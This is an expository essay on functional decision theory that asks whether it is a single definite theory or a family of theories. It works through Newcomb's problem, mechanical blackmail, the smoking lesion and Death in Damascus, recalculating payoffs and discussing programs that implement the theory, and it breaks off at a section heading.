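# Is functional decision theory one theory or a family of theories?

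## What functional decision theory asks an agent to suppose

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a rule for rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. They treat deliberation as a computation that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and produces a choice. The same computation can run in more than one place, such as in the agent's twin or in the mind of someone who is good at predicting her. Under FDT, she should choose as though she were setting the result of that computation wherever it runs.

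A decision theory is a general account of which option an agent should take, given what she believies and wants. The theories in this dispute all tell her to take the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, she works out how probable each outcome would be if she took that option, multiplies that probability by the value she puts on the outcome, and adds up the products. The theories differ mainly over what "if she took that option" means. Yudkowsky and Soares write this supposition as an arrow, so that P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of outcome o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent, having observed x, does a. Whether FDT is one theory, several, or not quite a theory yet depends largely on whether Yudkowsky and Soares settled what the arrow means.

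### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in such cases, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

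Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the arrow means ordinary conditional probability: how well off is the agent likely to be, given that she does this? Given that she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000. So the EDT agent one-boxes. (She has to give each option some probability beforehand, or there is nothing to condition on.)

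Under causal decision theory (CDT), the arrow means what the act would bring about. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent typically gets only $1,000. Many causal decision theorists don't see this as a problem for CDT, because they think the predictor is paying people to act irrationally by leaving money behind.

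According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) traced the split to two quantities, the conditional probability of an outcome given an act and the probability of a subjunctive conditional ("if I were to do this, that would happen"). The two usually agree. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learned that a sensible person took the $1, we would guess that she had a reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 on an ordinary day, she would have ended up with $99 less than if she had taken the $100.

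David Lewis accused EDT agents of "managing the news", or choosing acts because they would be pleasant to hear about. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove his point, since other theories also favour taking one box there. FDT is one of these theories, and its defenders want EDT's answer in this case while still judging acts, as CDT does, by what *would* happen. They therefore need some way for the contents of box B to depend on the agent's choice without being an effect of it.

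### Two calculators

Someone types 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe, and each shows 7336. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who has read one can be fairly sure what the other shows. They can't be certain, because a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function, and they call the relation subjunctive dependence.

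To rule out an ordinary common cause, such as the history that any two calculators on Earth share, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the calculators on different sides of the universe. Humans built one and aliens built the other, and each species discovered arithmetic for itself, but the displays still match. The colours of two calculators, by contrast, may be merely correlated. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. A scribe who copies down whatever the Paris calculator displays depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

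The agent corresponds to the calculator. Her decision function is the mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations to a choice. A good predictor has an accurate model of that function, so the prediction and the choice are related in roughly the same way as the two displays. A 1% error rate weakens this connection but does not remove it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) makes the general claim that implementations of the same function have identical results for logical reasons, even in counterfactual scenarios.

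The agent also needs to know, or guess, what the predictions are based on, because a good record isn't quite enough. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on the outcome of her deliberation. The same paper allows that an appointment book can depend on her decision function, provided she thinks it a reliable guide to where she will be. But a book compiled by studying her eyes could have the same record as one compiled by studying her reasoning.

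### An "if" that cannot be true

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives a short version of the rule, which is that an agent should choose whichever output of her decision algorithm has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. To follow this rule in Newcomb's problem, she supposes first that her algorithm returns "one box" and then that it returns "two boxes," and compares the outcomes.

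A function has only one output for a given input. If an agent's decision function returns "one box" given her current beliefs, goals and observations, it must do so in the same way that 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. Supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that the sum is 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Counterpossibles about mathematical or computational facts are often called logical counterfactuals, and FDT relies on them.

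CDT can also ask an agent to suppose something false. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will do exactly one thing, so any question about what she would get by doing something else is about what won't happen. But "her hand reaches for both boxes" conflicts only with the facts and the laws of nature. One can describe, without contradiction, a world where it happens, but not a world where 6288 + 1048 is 3159.

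The usual tools don't work when the supposition is impossible. Conditional probability is undefined when the "if" clause has probability zero, a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein also raise against EDT. The usual semantics for counterfactuals evaluates a conditional at the nearest possible worlds where the "if" clause holds. Here there are no such worlds, so every such conditional is true by convention. "If my function returned two boxes, box B would be empty" and "if my function returned two boxes, box B would be full" are both true, so an agent can't use them to choose. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore asks for *non-trivial* logical counterfactuals, where some of these conditionals are true and others false.

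Until she finishes deliberating, the agent doesn't know which of her suppositions is impossible. Mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures in the same state of ignorance. This ignorance explains how she can consider both outputs without either seeming nonsensical to her, but it doesn't determine what else she should change when she imagines one of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?" She works out how well she would do with each of a list of other functions and imitates the best. This supposition is not in itself impossible, since people can and do decide in different ways. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has modelled her actual function, d. If she imagines running some other function, f, and leaves the predictor alone, the prediction stays the same and is no longer linked to her choice.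 To keep the link, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f, which again means supposing that d behaves as it doesn't.

### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as their equation (4):

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, which represents how strongly she believes various things. It includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, which the distribution in a textbook problem does not. For example, it might have a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336. G is the dependence graph, whose arrows show which variables change when another does, and it covers logical as well as causal dependence. The letter x stands for what she has observed, and a for an available action. V is the value of the outcome to her, E is the expectation (the probability-weighted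 average), and "argmax over a" means the action that maximizes the expression that follows.

"FDT(P, G, x)" occurs twice, with different meanings. On the left it is the action the agent ends up taking. Inside the brackets, where Yudkowsky and Soares underline its letters to mark the difference, it names the variable in her model that represents what her own procedure returns on these inputs. The apparent circularity is harmless, since she can have a variable for the answer before she knows the answer, and a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

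The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The operation sets a variable in a causal graph to a value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. In CDT the agent performs it on her physical act, so the rule is argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where OBS is the variable for her observations. In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, her predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to box B. Setting the act to "one box" removes the arrow from her predisposition to her act. Only the outcome and its value are downstream of the act, so the probability that box B is full doesn't change.

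The FDT agent's graph has the output of her decision function at the top, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. Setting that output to "one box" affects both, and box B is then full with probability 0.99. Her expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. FDT, EDT and CDT agree when everything that correlates with the act is an effect of the act.

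In this example, FDT departs from CDT only because G includes an arrow between the decision function and the prediction. Without that arrow, the same equation returns "two boxes". G is an input to the equation, and the 2017 paper gives no method for working it out.

FDT handles observations in an unusual way. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees, which removes from her calculation any scenarios where she would have seen something else. An FDT agent keeps those scenarios, and her observation determines which variable she intervenes on. If she sees x, she sets FDT(P, G, x); if she had seen y, she would have set FDT(P, G, y).

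In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the other box. Under CDT, an agent who sees both boxes full is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, because she can see that box B isn't empty. Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision function for the input "full". The prediction depends on that output, so when she supposes that the output is "two boxes", she must also suppose that box B is probably empty, even though she can see the money in it, and she therefore leaves the $1,000.

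### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Two older proposals contain much of this. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), which he wrote up in 2010, also treats a choice as fixing the output of an abstract computation, but its agent still updates on what she observes. Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. In that post, a program works out what would follow if it returned one output instead of another on its present input, and it does no explicit updating.

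An agent can also look either for the best act given the observation she has made (action selection) or for the best complete rule from possible observations to acts (policy selection). This choice does not line up with the names of the theories. In 2010, Wei Dai used a game like this one to correct his own first proposal. Two copies of one program sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 on a screen, the other sees 2, and each must press button A or button B. Each wins $10 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise.

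With action selection, the copy that sees 1 asks which output is best for the input 1. That depends on what the program returns for the input 2, and nothing in the set-up favours either answer. If the copy rates them equally likely, A and B each have an expected value of $5. The copy that sees 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies press A and lose.

With policy selection, each copy initially ignores its number and lists the four possible rules: A on both numbers, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, and B on 1 and A on 2. The last two win. Both copies go through the list in the same way, so they choose the same winning rule, and then each applies it to its own number. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) gives the general procedure, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the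 best one, and applies it to whatever input arrives. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, the best policy is the one that looks best by the agent's *prior* beliefs, which she held before observing anything.

Equation (4) selects acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies. They set the distinction aside because, they say, it matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. The button game is such a dilemma, so the equation and the preferred version can give different results even in a game with two players and two buttons.

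### Three answers

One can hold that FDT is a definite theory all the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a single simple decision rule", and they claim that, given a probabilistic model and an account of the subjunctive dependencies, it yields a procedure one can follow step by step. A defender can add that CDT has the same structure. It too takes a graph as input, and few people conclude that there is no such thing as CDT. (Soares had been less forgiving in 2015, when he and Fallenstein called CDT "underspecified" partly because it isn't obvious how to draw a graph with the agent's action as a single node.)

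FDT may instead be a family of theories that share a principle but differ on whether the agent chooses acts or policies, which systems count as computing the agent's function, and what changes when its output changes. On this view, each way of settling these questions gives a version of FDT, and different versions can give different advice about the same case. LessWrong's introduction to logical decision theories, the wider class to which people usually assign FDT, describes that class as having "several families" under the one principle that an agent should choose as if controlling a logical output. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention functional decision theorists who don't fully endorse their equations.

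On the harshest view, FDT isn't yet complete enough to have verdicts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He complains that the paper never explains how to compute probabilities under a counterpossible supposition. If that gap is as serious as he thinks, then whoever draws the arrow from the decision function to the prediction has already assumed the answer that the equation returns. Levinstein and Soares grant that a full specification needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has. They deny that this matters in the cases they discuss, because they say it is clear enough there what the dependencies should be.

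## The case that it is one definite theory

Calculation can partly settle whether FDT has definite verdicts. If the dependencies in the standard cases are as clear as Levinstein and Soares think, anyone who puts them into equation (4) should get the same answer. The calculations are short and worth redoing because the 2017 paper misprints a few figures.

### Three verdicts

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for an EDT agent who one-boxes, but a 99% chance of $1,000,000 is worth $990,000 to her too.) More generally, if the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the agent decides, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p). An FDT agent therefore takes one box if p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip, and both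 boxes if p is lower.

In the transparent version, an agent who sees that box B is full sets her output for the input "full". To work out the consequences, she also needs q, the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty.

Suppose that the agent's output for "full" is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and leaves box B empty. She then takes the $1,000 with probability q, which depends on her output for "empty". The expected value of one-boxing is therefore $990,000 + $10q.

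If the agent's output for "full" is "two boxes", the predictor leaves box B empty with probability 0.99, and she then gets $1,000 with probability q. The predictor fills the box by mistake with probability 0.01, and she then gets $1,001,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $10,010 + $990q. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the first term as "$110,00".) Since q lies between 0 and 1, one-boxing is worth at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, so she takes only box B when she sees that it is full, whatever she thinks she would do if it were empty.

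Equation (4) also determines what she would do if box B were empty. The prediction depends only on what she would do if it were full, so taking both boxes when box B is empty gains her $1,000 and changes nothing else. Hence q is 1, and her complete rule is to leave the $1,000 when box B is full and take it when box B is empty. This rule is worth $990,010, more than any of the other three. Unlike in the button game, she can choose her outputs one at a time and still reach the best rule.

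The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case contains a more serious slip, an extra term, "OBS = full", which belongs in CDT's rule and not in equation (4). An agent who conditioned on that term would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Their calculation omits the term and follows equation (4).

The third case is "mechanical blackmail", from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received the program's letter notifying them of the blackmail.

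CDT and EDT agents pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function for the input "letter". If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, the output "pay" means that the letter comes and she loses $1,000, while "refuse" means that it never comes and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing costs $1,000,000e on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses when e is below 0.1% and pays when it is above. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and the agent refuses. In the other, they say that she pays at "0.011%", but refusing would cost only $110 on average there. The figure should be 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100.

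At an error rate of 0.09%, the agent refuses even though the letter in her hand shows that the blackmailer has made one of these rare errors and refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that conclusions like this are odd. But the advice is precise. FDT gives an exact error rate above which the agent should give in, so it isn't a general policy of standing up to blackmailers.

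### The same rule with a different graph

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that they never have to adjust the rule to fit the case. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent can't both take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in another puzzle, the smoking lesion. In this puzzle, smoking is harmless, and smokers tend to die of lung cancer only because an arterial lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a CDT agent smokes because smoking won't give her the lesion.

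An FDT agent smokes as well. Her graph has an arrow from her decision function to her act but none to the cancer, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. When she supposes that her function returns "smoke", the probability that she has the lesion doesn't change. If that probability is p, the expected value of smoking is higher by p × $1,000. The difference depends on p because, in Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion changes what she wants, so she isn't sure which of two functions she is computing. They think the puzzle is "badly confused" and would like philosophers to drop it. The same agent therefore one-boxes and smokes, using equation (4) both times and changing only the graph.

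Critics of FDT also treat it as giving verdicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says without hedging that FDT recommends one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem, staying silent in a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin, and letting the secret come out in a blackmail case. He rejects some of this advice, which presupposes that FDT gives it. This is compatible with his other complaint, that the FDT paper never explains how to compute the probabilities, because one can often tell what a theory's proponents want it to imply before anyone has shown that it does.

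### Whether CDT is any better off

CDT needs a graph too, so a defender of FDT can argue that a missing input doesn't stop FDT from being a theory. If it did, it would stop CDT as well.

CDT has no single agreed formulation, yet philosophers call all the versions CDT. Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of subjunctive conditionals. In 1981, David Lewis had the agent spread her belief over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does, and then average an act's value across them. Brian Skyrms averaged over the factors outside the agent's influence. In 1999, James Joyce used probabilities under a causal supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt Pearl's version, which uses the "do" operation on a graph, because they find it the most complete and one of the easiest to formalize. Lewis thought the versions of his day differed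 mainly in emphasis and formulation.

Some of the differences affect what the agent does. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he can predict perfectly where she will be. She can stay, or she can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Under CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus and would rather flee, but once she expects to flee, she thinks he will be in Aleppo and would rather stay.

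Gibbard and Harper said that CDT is unstable here. Joyce later proposed that the agent should keep revising her beliefs about what she will do until she is indifferent between the two cities. This happens when she gives staying a probability of 50.05%, because the slightly higher risk of meeting Death in Damascus then cancels out the $1,000 she saves. So one version of CDT leaves her going back and forth, and another has her pick a city more or less at random. FDT is more definite, at least in this case. Whichever city an FDT agent's function returns, Death will be there, so she stays and keeps the $1,000.

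Joyce also proved a theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares use to place FDT in the same family as EDT and CDT. Roughly, any agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximize expected utility, but the theorem leaves open what she should believe would happen if she acted differently. EDT, CDT and FDT differ in how they specify those beliefs. A CDT agent's hypothetical scenarios must respect causal constraints, and an FDT agent's must respect logical constraints as well. On this account, FDT has the same kind of content as CDT and just as much structure.

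One can accept the parity and draw the opposite conclusion. In a comment on riceissa's LessWrong post *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski says that there are many ways to formalize causal counterfactuals and that they may have significantly different consequences. He regards CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT as clusters of ideas, each of which people can make precise in more than one way. If he is right, FDT is one theory only in the loose sense that CDT is. A defender of FDT might be happy with that, since most critics don't grant that FDT is as definite as CDT.

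### Where the parity breaks down

Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They aren't sure it can be done satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They say equation (4) therefore rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's rule, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

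FDT's lack of a method for finding its graph can't by itself show that it isn't a theory. Gibbard and Harper published their account of CDT in 1978 and Lewis published his in 1981, but the works by Pearl that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on date from 1996 and 2000. If a decision theory needed such a method, CDT wouldn't have been a theory for most of its first two decades, and hardly anyone would say that.

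But even before Pearl, causal decision theorists who disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer knew what sort of evidence would settle it. They could make some people smoke, stop others from smoking, and count the deaths. No one can make a function return a different output for the same input and then watch what the predictor does. The closest possible experiment is to show the predictor agents who reason differently but have the same eye colour. This can reveal whether she is responding to their reasoning or their eye colour, which is enough for the clearest cases. It can't show what else would be different if this particular function had a different output, and people who disagree about that may not agree on what would count as evidence.

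A defender could also let the agent be unsure about the graph. Causal decision theorists already allow for this. *Interventionist decision theory* (2018), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, is part of the work that uses causal graphs to determine what agents should do when they don't know the causal structure of their situation.

The same approach works for FDT in Newcomb's problem. Let c be the agent's probability that the prediction depends on her decision function. One-boxing gains her $979,000 on average if it does and loses her $1,000 if it doesn't, so one-boxing is better whenever c is above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

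This makes the verdict in Newcomb's problem very robust, because so much money is at stake on one side. But it helps only if "the prediction depends on my decision function" can be true or false, so that an agent can give it a probability. Few people doubt that the corresponding claim in CDT, which is about what causes what, has a truth value, but defenders of FDT still have to justify the same confidence about their claim.

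### FDT as a program

If FDT yields a step-by-step procedure, someone should be able to program it. Several people have, and their programs show which parts of the theory the programmer has to supply.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) is the most direct attempt to make the theory look simple. It represents a dilemma as a program called the environment, and the agent's way of choosing as a second program called the policy. The environment takes a policy as its input, runs it, and returns a utility. The rule is to try every policy and keep the one with the highest utility, without using a "do" operation or a graph.

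The post's first example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the post's version, the agent plays against its exact twin. The environment runs the policy twice, once for the agent's move and once for the twin's. A policy that cooperates scores 10 and one that defects scores −5. The payoffs for unequal moves, 20 and −20, never occur. The program for Newcomb's problem has almost the same form, with the predictor in place of the twin.

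The post turns this into CDT by adding a line that overwrites the agent's move after the predictor has run the policy. Two-boxing then wins, because the new move comes from outside the program that the predictor examined. The post compares this to a cosmic ray that hits a one-boxing machine at the last moment and makes it take both boxes. On this view, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about what sort of world the agent is in, and once they agree about that, a decision theory has little left to add.

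This formulation avoids impossible suppositions because each policy on the list is a program that someone could run. FDT′, the variant where the agent considers using a different decision function, avoids them in the same way. The predictor's behaviour changes along with the agent's because the programmer wrote a line that makes the environment run the policy being tried in both places. The post's comment on that line, "since your twin plays your policy", is plainly right for an exact twin. For a predictor who uses her own methods and is usually right, the programmer would have to decide what to write instead. The post calls the original FDT operator "somewhat fuzzy" and lists the question of which variables depend on each other among the details still to work out.

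### A population of FDT agents

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between FDT agents and others. His first simulation had 10,000 agents, who met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected, and a third used FDT. The defectors represented CDT agents, who always defect in a single game of this kind. After 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, both selected at random with odds that favoured agents who had scored well, and 0.1% changed type at random. The simulation ran for 750 generations.

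Before each game, every agent receives a signal of her opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents have to work out what to do for each of the three possible signals. Topper shows that they cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation, this earns them an average of 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

FDT agents did well under most of the conditions Topper tried. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved like defectors and spread at the same rate. At around 65%, they began to take over. When CDT agents started as about nine-tenths of the population, FDT agents still won eventually, but only because random changes of type kept adding to their numbers. Without those changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

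Topper had to specify himself how agents' choices depend on each other. In his model, two FDT agents who receive the same signal must make the same choice, while two who receive different signals may choose differently. He notes the odd result that an agent who gets a mistaken signal still defects, even when everyone in the population uses FDT and everyone knows it. He would prefer that agents choose alike whenever they have the same beliefs, however they formed them, but he leaves that for a more refined model. Under his rule, agents in an all-FDT population average 6.7 per game. Under the belief rule, they would all cooperate and average 7, because each would be certain of facing another FDT agent. Both rules use the same decision theory but differ in what counts as the same input.

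Topper's second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with payoffs of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. He assumed, as equation (4) implies, that an agent who sees an empty box B takes the smaller sum, which is the same as setting q to 1. FDT agents took over so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when the whole population had started out as CDT agents. He then picked payoffs and accuracies at random, with accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

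The third game shows how much can depend on choices like these. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average. A third of the players guess at random, a third use CDT and a third use FDT. Topper's FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will guess as they do, and guess 21.05. His CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate and guess 23.68. Two-thirds of the average is then 21.05, so the FDT agents are exactly right.

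But CDT allows an agent to predict what other CDT agents will guess, as long as she treats their guesses as independent of hers. If Topper's CDT agents had made that prediction correctly, both groups would have guessed 20, and both would have been exactly right. He concedes that his CDT agents' behaviour is "rather shallow". The FDT agents did better in this game because of how he programmed the CDT agents, so their lead isn't evidence about the two theories.

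The simulations support the claim that FDT is definite enough to run. They cannot show that it is the only procedure one could run under that name, because Topper chose the dependencies himself. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that finding the dependencies in raw data is the main open problem.

### "Some particular sub-variant"

More than six years after riceissa's post appeared, Alex Flint commented on it that he had implemented CDT, EDT and something he was "generically calling 'FDT'" in Python, with about 45 lines of code for the theories themselves. The program lists the possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities, intervenes on a chosen node, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. He guessed that he had written "some particular sub-variant of FDT", and he asked for advice on adding UDT.

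His program could not yet represent observations. It could handle the ordinary Newcomb problem, but not the transparent version or mechanical blackmail, where the agent sees something before she acts. Nor could anyone tell from it whether he had implemented action selection or policy selection, because a policy is just an act when there is nothing to observe. He would have had to choose between them as soon as he added observations. riceissa's comparison already lists them as separate theories, "FDT-action" and "FDT-policy".

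*Implementing Decision Theory*, a similar project, goes further in formalizing the dilemmas. It has a formal language that can express Newcomb's problem, the transparent version, Death in Damascus, the smoking lesion and several others, and a simulator that logs each step of an agent's calculation. It implements CDT, EDT and UDT, though its author admits that parts of the project work poorly or even incorrectly. Anyone writing a dilemma in such a language has to specify exactly who predicts what, along with many other details that a story in English leaves to the reader.

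### From graphs to choices

Suppose two people both accept equation (4) and apply it correctly, but still disagree about mechanical blackmail. One draws an arrow from the agent's decision function to the blackmailer's prediction, and the equation returns "refuse". The other leaves the arrow out, so the probability that the letter comes is a fixed number b, whatever the agent's function returns. Paying then costs 1,000b on average and refusing costs 1,000,000b, so the equation returns "pay".

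FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it down, is a single definite theory in the sense that equation (4) is a function from a probability distribution, a graph and an observation to a choice, apart from ties. Two people who use it and reach different verdicts must have put in different probabilities or different graphs, so they know where to look for their disagreement. The equation doesn't determine whether the graph for the story about the letter should include the arrow. Almost everyone would draw it in this case, because the blackmailer is explicitly described as predicting the agent perfectly.

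## What the founding papers leave open

Equation (4) requires a graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have explained how to draw one. They point out this gap and several others in the main text and in footnotes. Some gaps concern only notation, but others affect what an FDT agent does.

### Whether the graphs are essential

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that one could formalize CDT and FDT without Pearl's graphs, and that their arguments rely only on the independence relations that the graphs encode. This is right for CDT, since any formalism that makes the contents of box B independent of the agent's act implies that she should take both boxes.

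FDT needs more than that, because although an independence is enough for its advice in the smoking lesion puzzle, its advice in Newcomb's problem depends on how strong a *dependence* is. If changing the agent's output from "two boxes" to "one box" raised the probability of a full box by less than a tenth of a percentage point, she would take both. So anyone who replaces the graphs with something else has to say how strong each dependence is. Once they have, the choice of notation doesn't affect the advice.

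### The "true" operator

Just before equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares write a rule that has no graph in it:

FDT*(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

The "true" operator takes a logical sentence and changes the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where that sentence holds. One example is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. The agent applies the same operator to sentences about herself, supposing that her function returns "one box", seeing how good the resulting scenario is, and then doing the same for "two boxes".

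If someone could define this operator, FDT would always give the same advice to two agents with the same probabilities and observation, except in ties. The theory would then be more complete than it is in equation (4). But Yudkowsky and Soares say that it isn't clear how to define the operator, and that they don't have to, because FDT can instead require the agent's beliefs to come with a graph that shows how changing one logical variable affects the others. The agent can then use Pearl's "do" operator.

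The graph raises the same difficulty as the operator. To draw the graph, one needs to know what else changes when a logical sentence changes its truth value, which the "true" operator was supposed to work out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a different output of the FDT algorithm to a world where Fermat's last theorem is false, and say that elliptic curves should have different properties in that world.

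The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connects it to elliptic curves. A counterexample would produce a curve that isn't modular, and Andrew Wiles proved that all curves of the relevant kind are modular. But someone who imagines the theorem is false could reject Wiles's result, or keep it and reject the step from the counterexample to the curve. These choices lead to two different graphs, and equation (4) can be used with either.

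### How an agent would find the dependencies

In their section on subjunctive dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of how an agent identifies what depends on her function, and so how she would find the correct graph. They require only that, when she imagines different choices, she imagines changes in "all and only" the things that depend on the function's output. "All" excludes CDT's approach, which holds the prediction fixed, and "only" excludes EDT's, which lets the lesion vary with the smoking.

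They think this gap is tolerable because the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". An FDT agent needs to answer only fairly narrow questions rather than evaluate every impossible supposition. For example, she needs to know how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm returned something else. People often notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account, so reasonable heuristics must exist. This is a good reason to expect answers in easy cases, but a weaker reason to expect different people's heuristics to agree in hard ones.

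In the section on subjunctive dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares promise further discussion in the section with the equations. There, they call the problem open and, in a footnote, refer readers back to the earlier section for resources. That section offers two reading lists, one on counterpossibles and one on uncertainty about logical facts.

An endnote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests the beginning of a method. Since FDT uses Pearl-style graphs, one can partly read the dependencies off the agent's conditional probabilities. The method would apply easily to the case the endnote is attached to, where the predictor looks only at eye colour. Once the agent knows her eye colour, learning what her function returns tells her nothing more about the prediction, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from the function's output to the prediction. If the predictor studies her reasoning instead,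 knowing her eye colour doesn't make the output irrelevant to the prediction.

But the probabilities can't determine which way an arrow points. Suppose the agent's output and the prediction match 99% of the time. A graph with an arrow from the output to the prediction fits this, and so does a graph with the arrow reversed. In the first graph, setting the output changes the prediction, and equation (4) returns "one box". In the second, setting the output removes the arrow into it and leaves the prediction unchanged, so equation (4) returns "two boxes".

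Excluding the second graph requires a principle that isn't statistical. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a suitable one while discussing a different case. A function's output is fixed given its inputs, so a brain lesion can't help determine it. The same reasoning applies to a prediction, which is also a physical event. It doesn't apply to other mathematical facts, and an agent's function may well be connected to some of those.

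### Conditioning on the output

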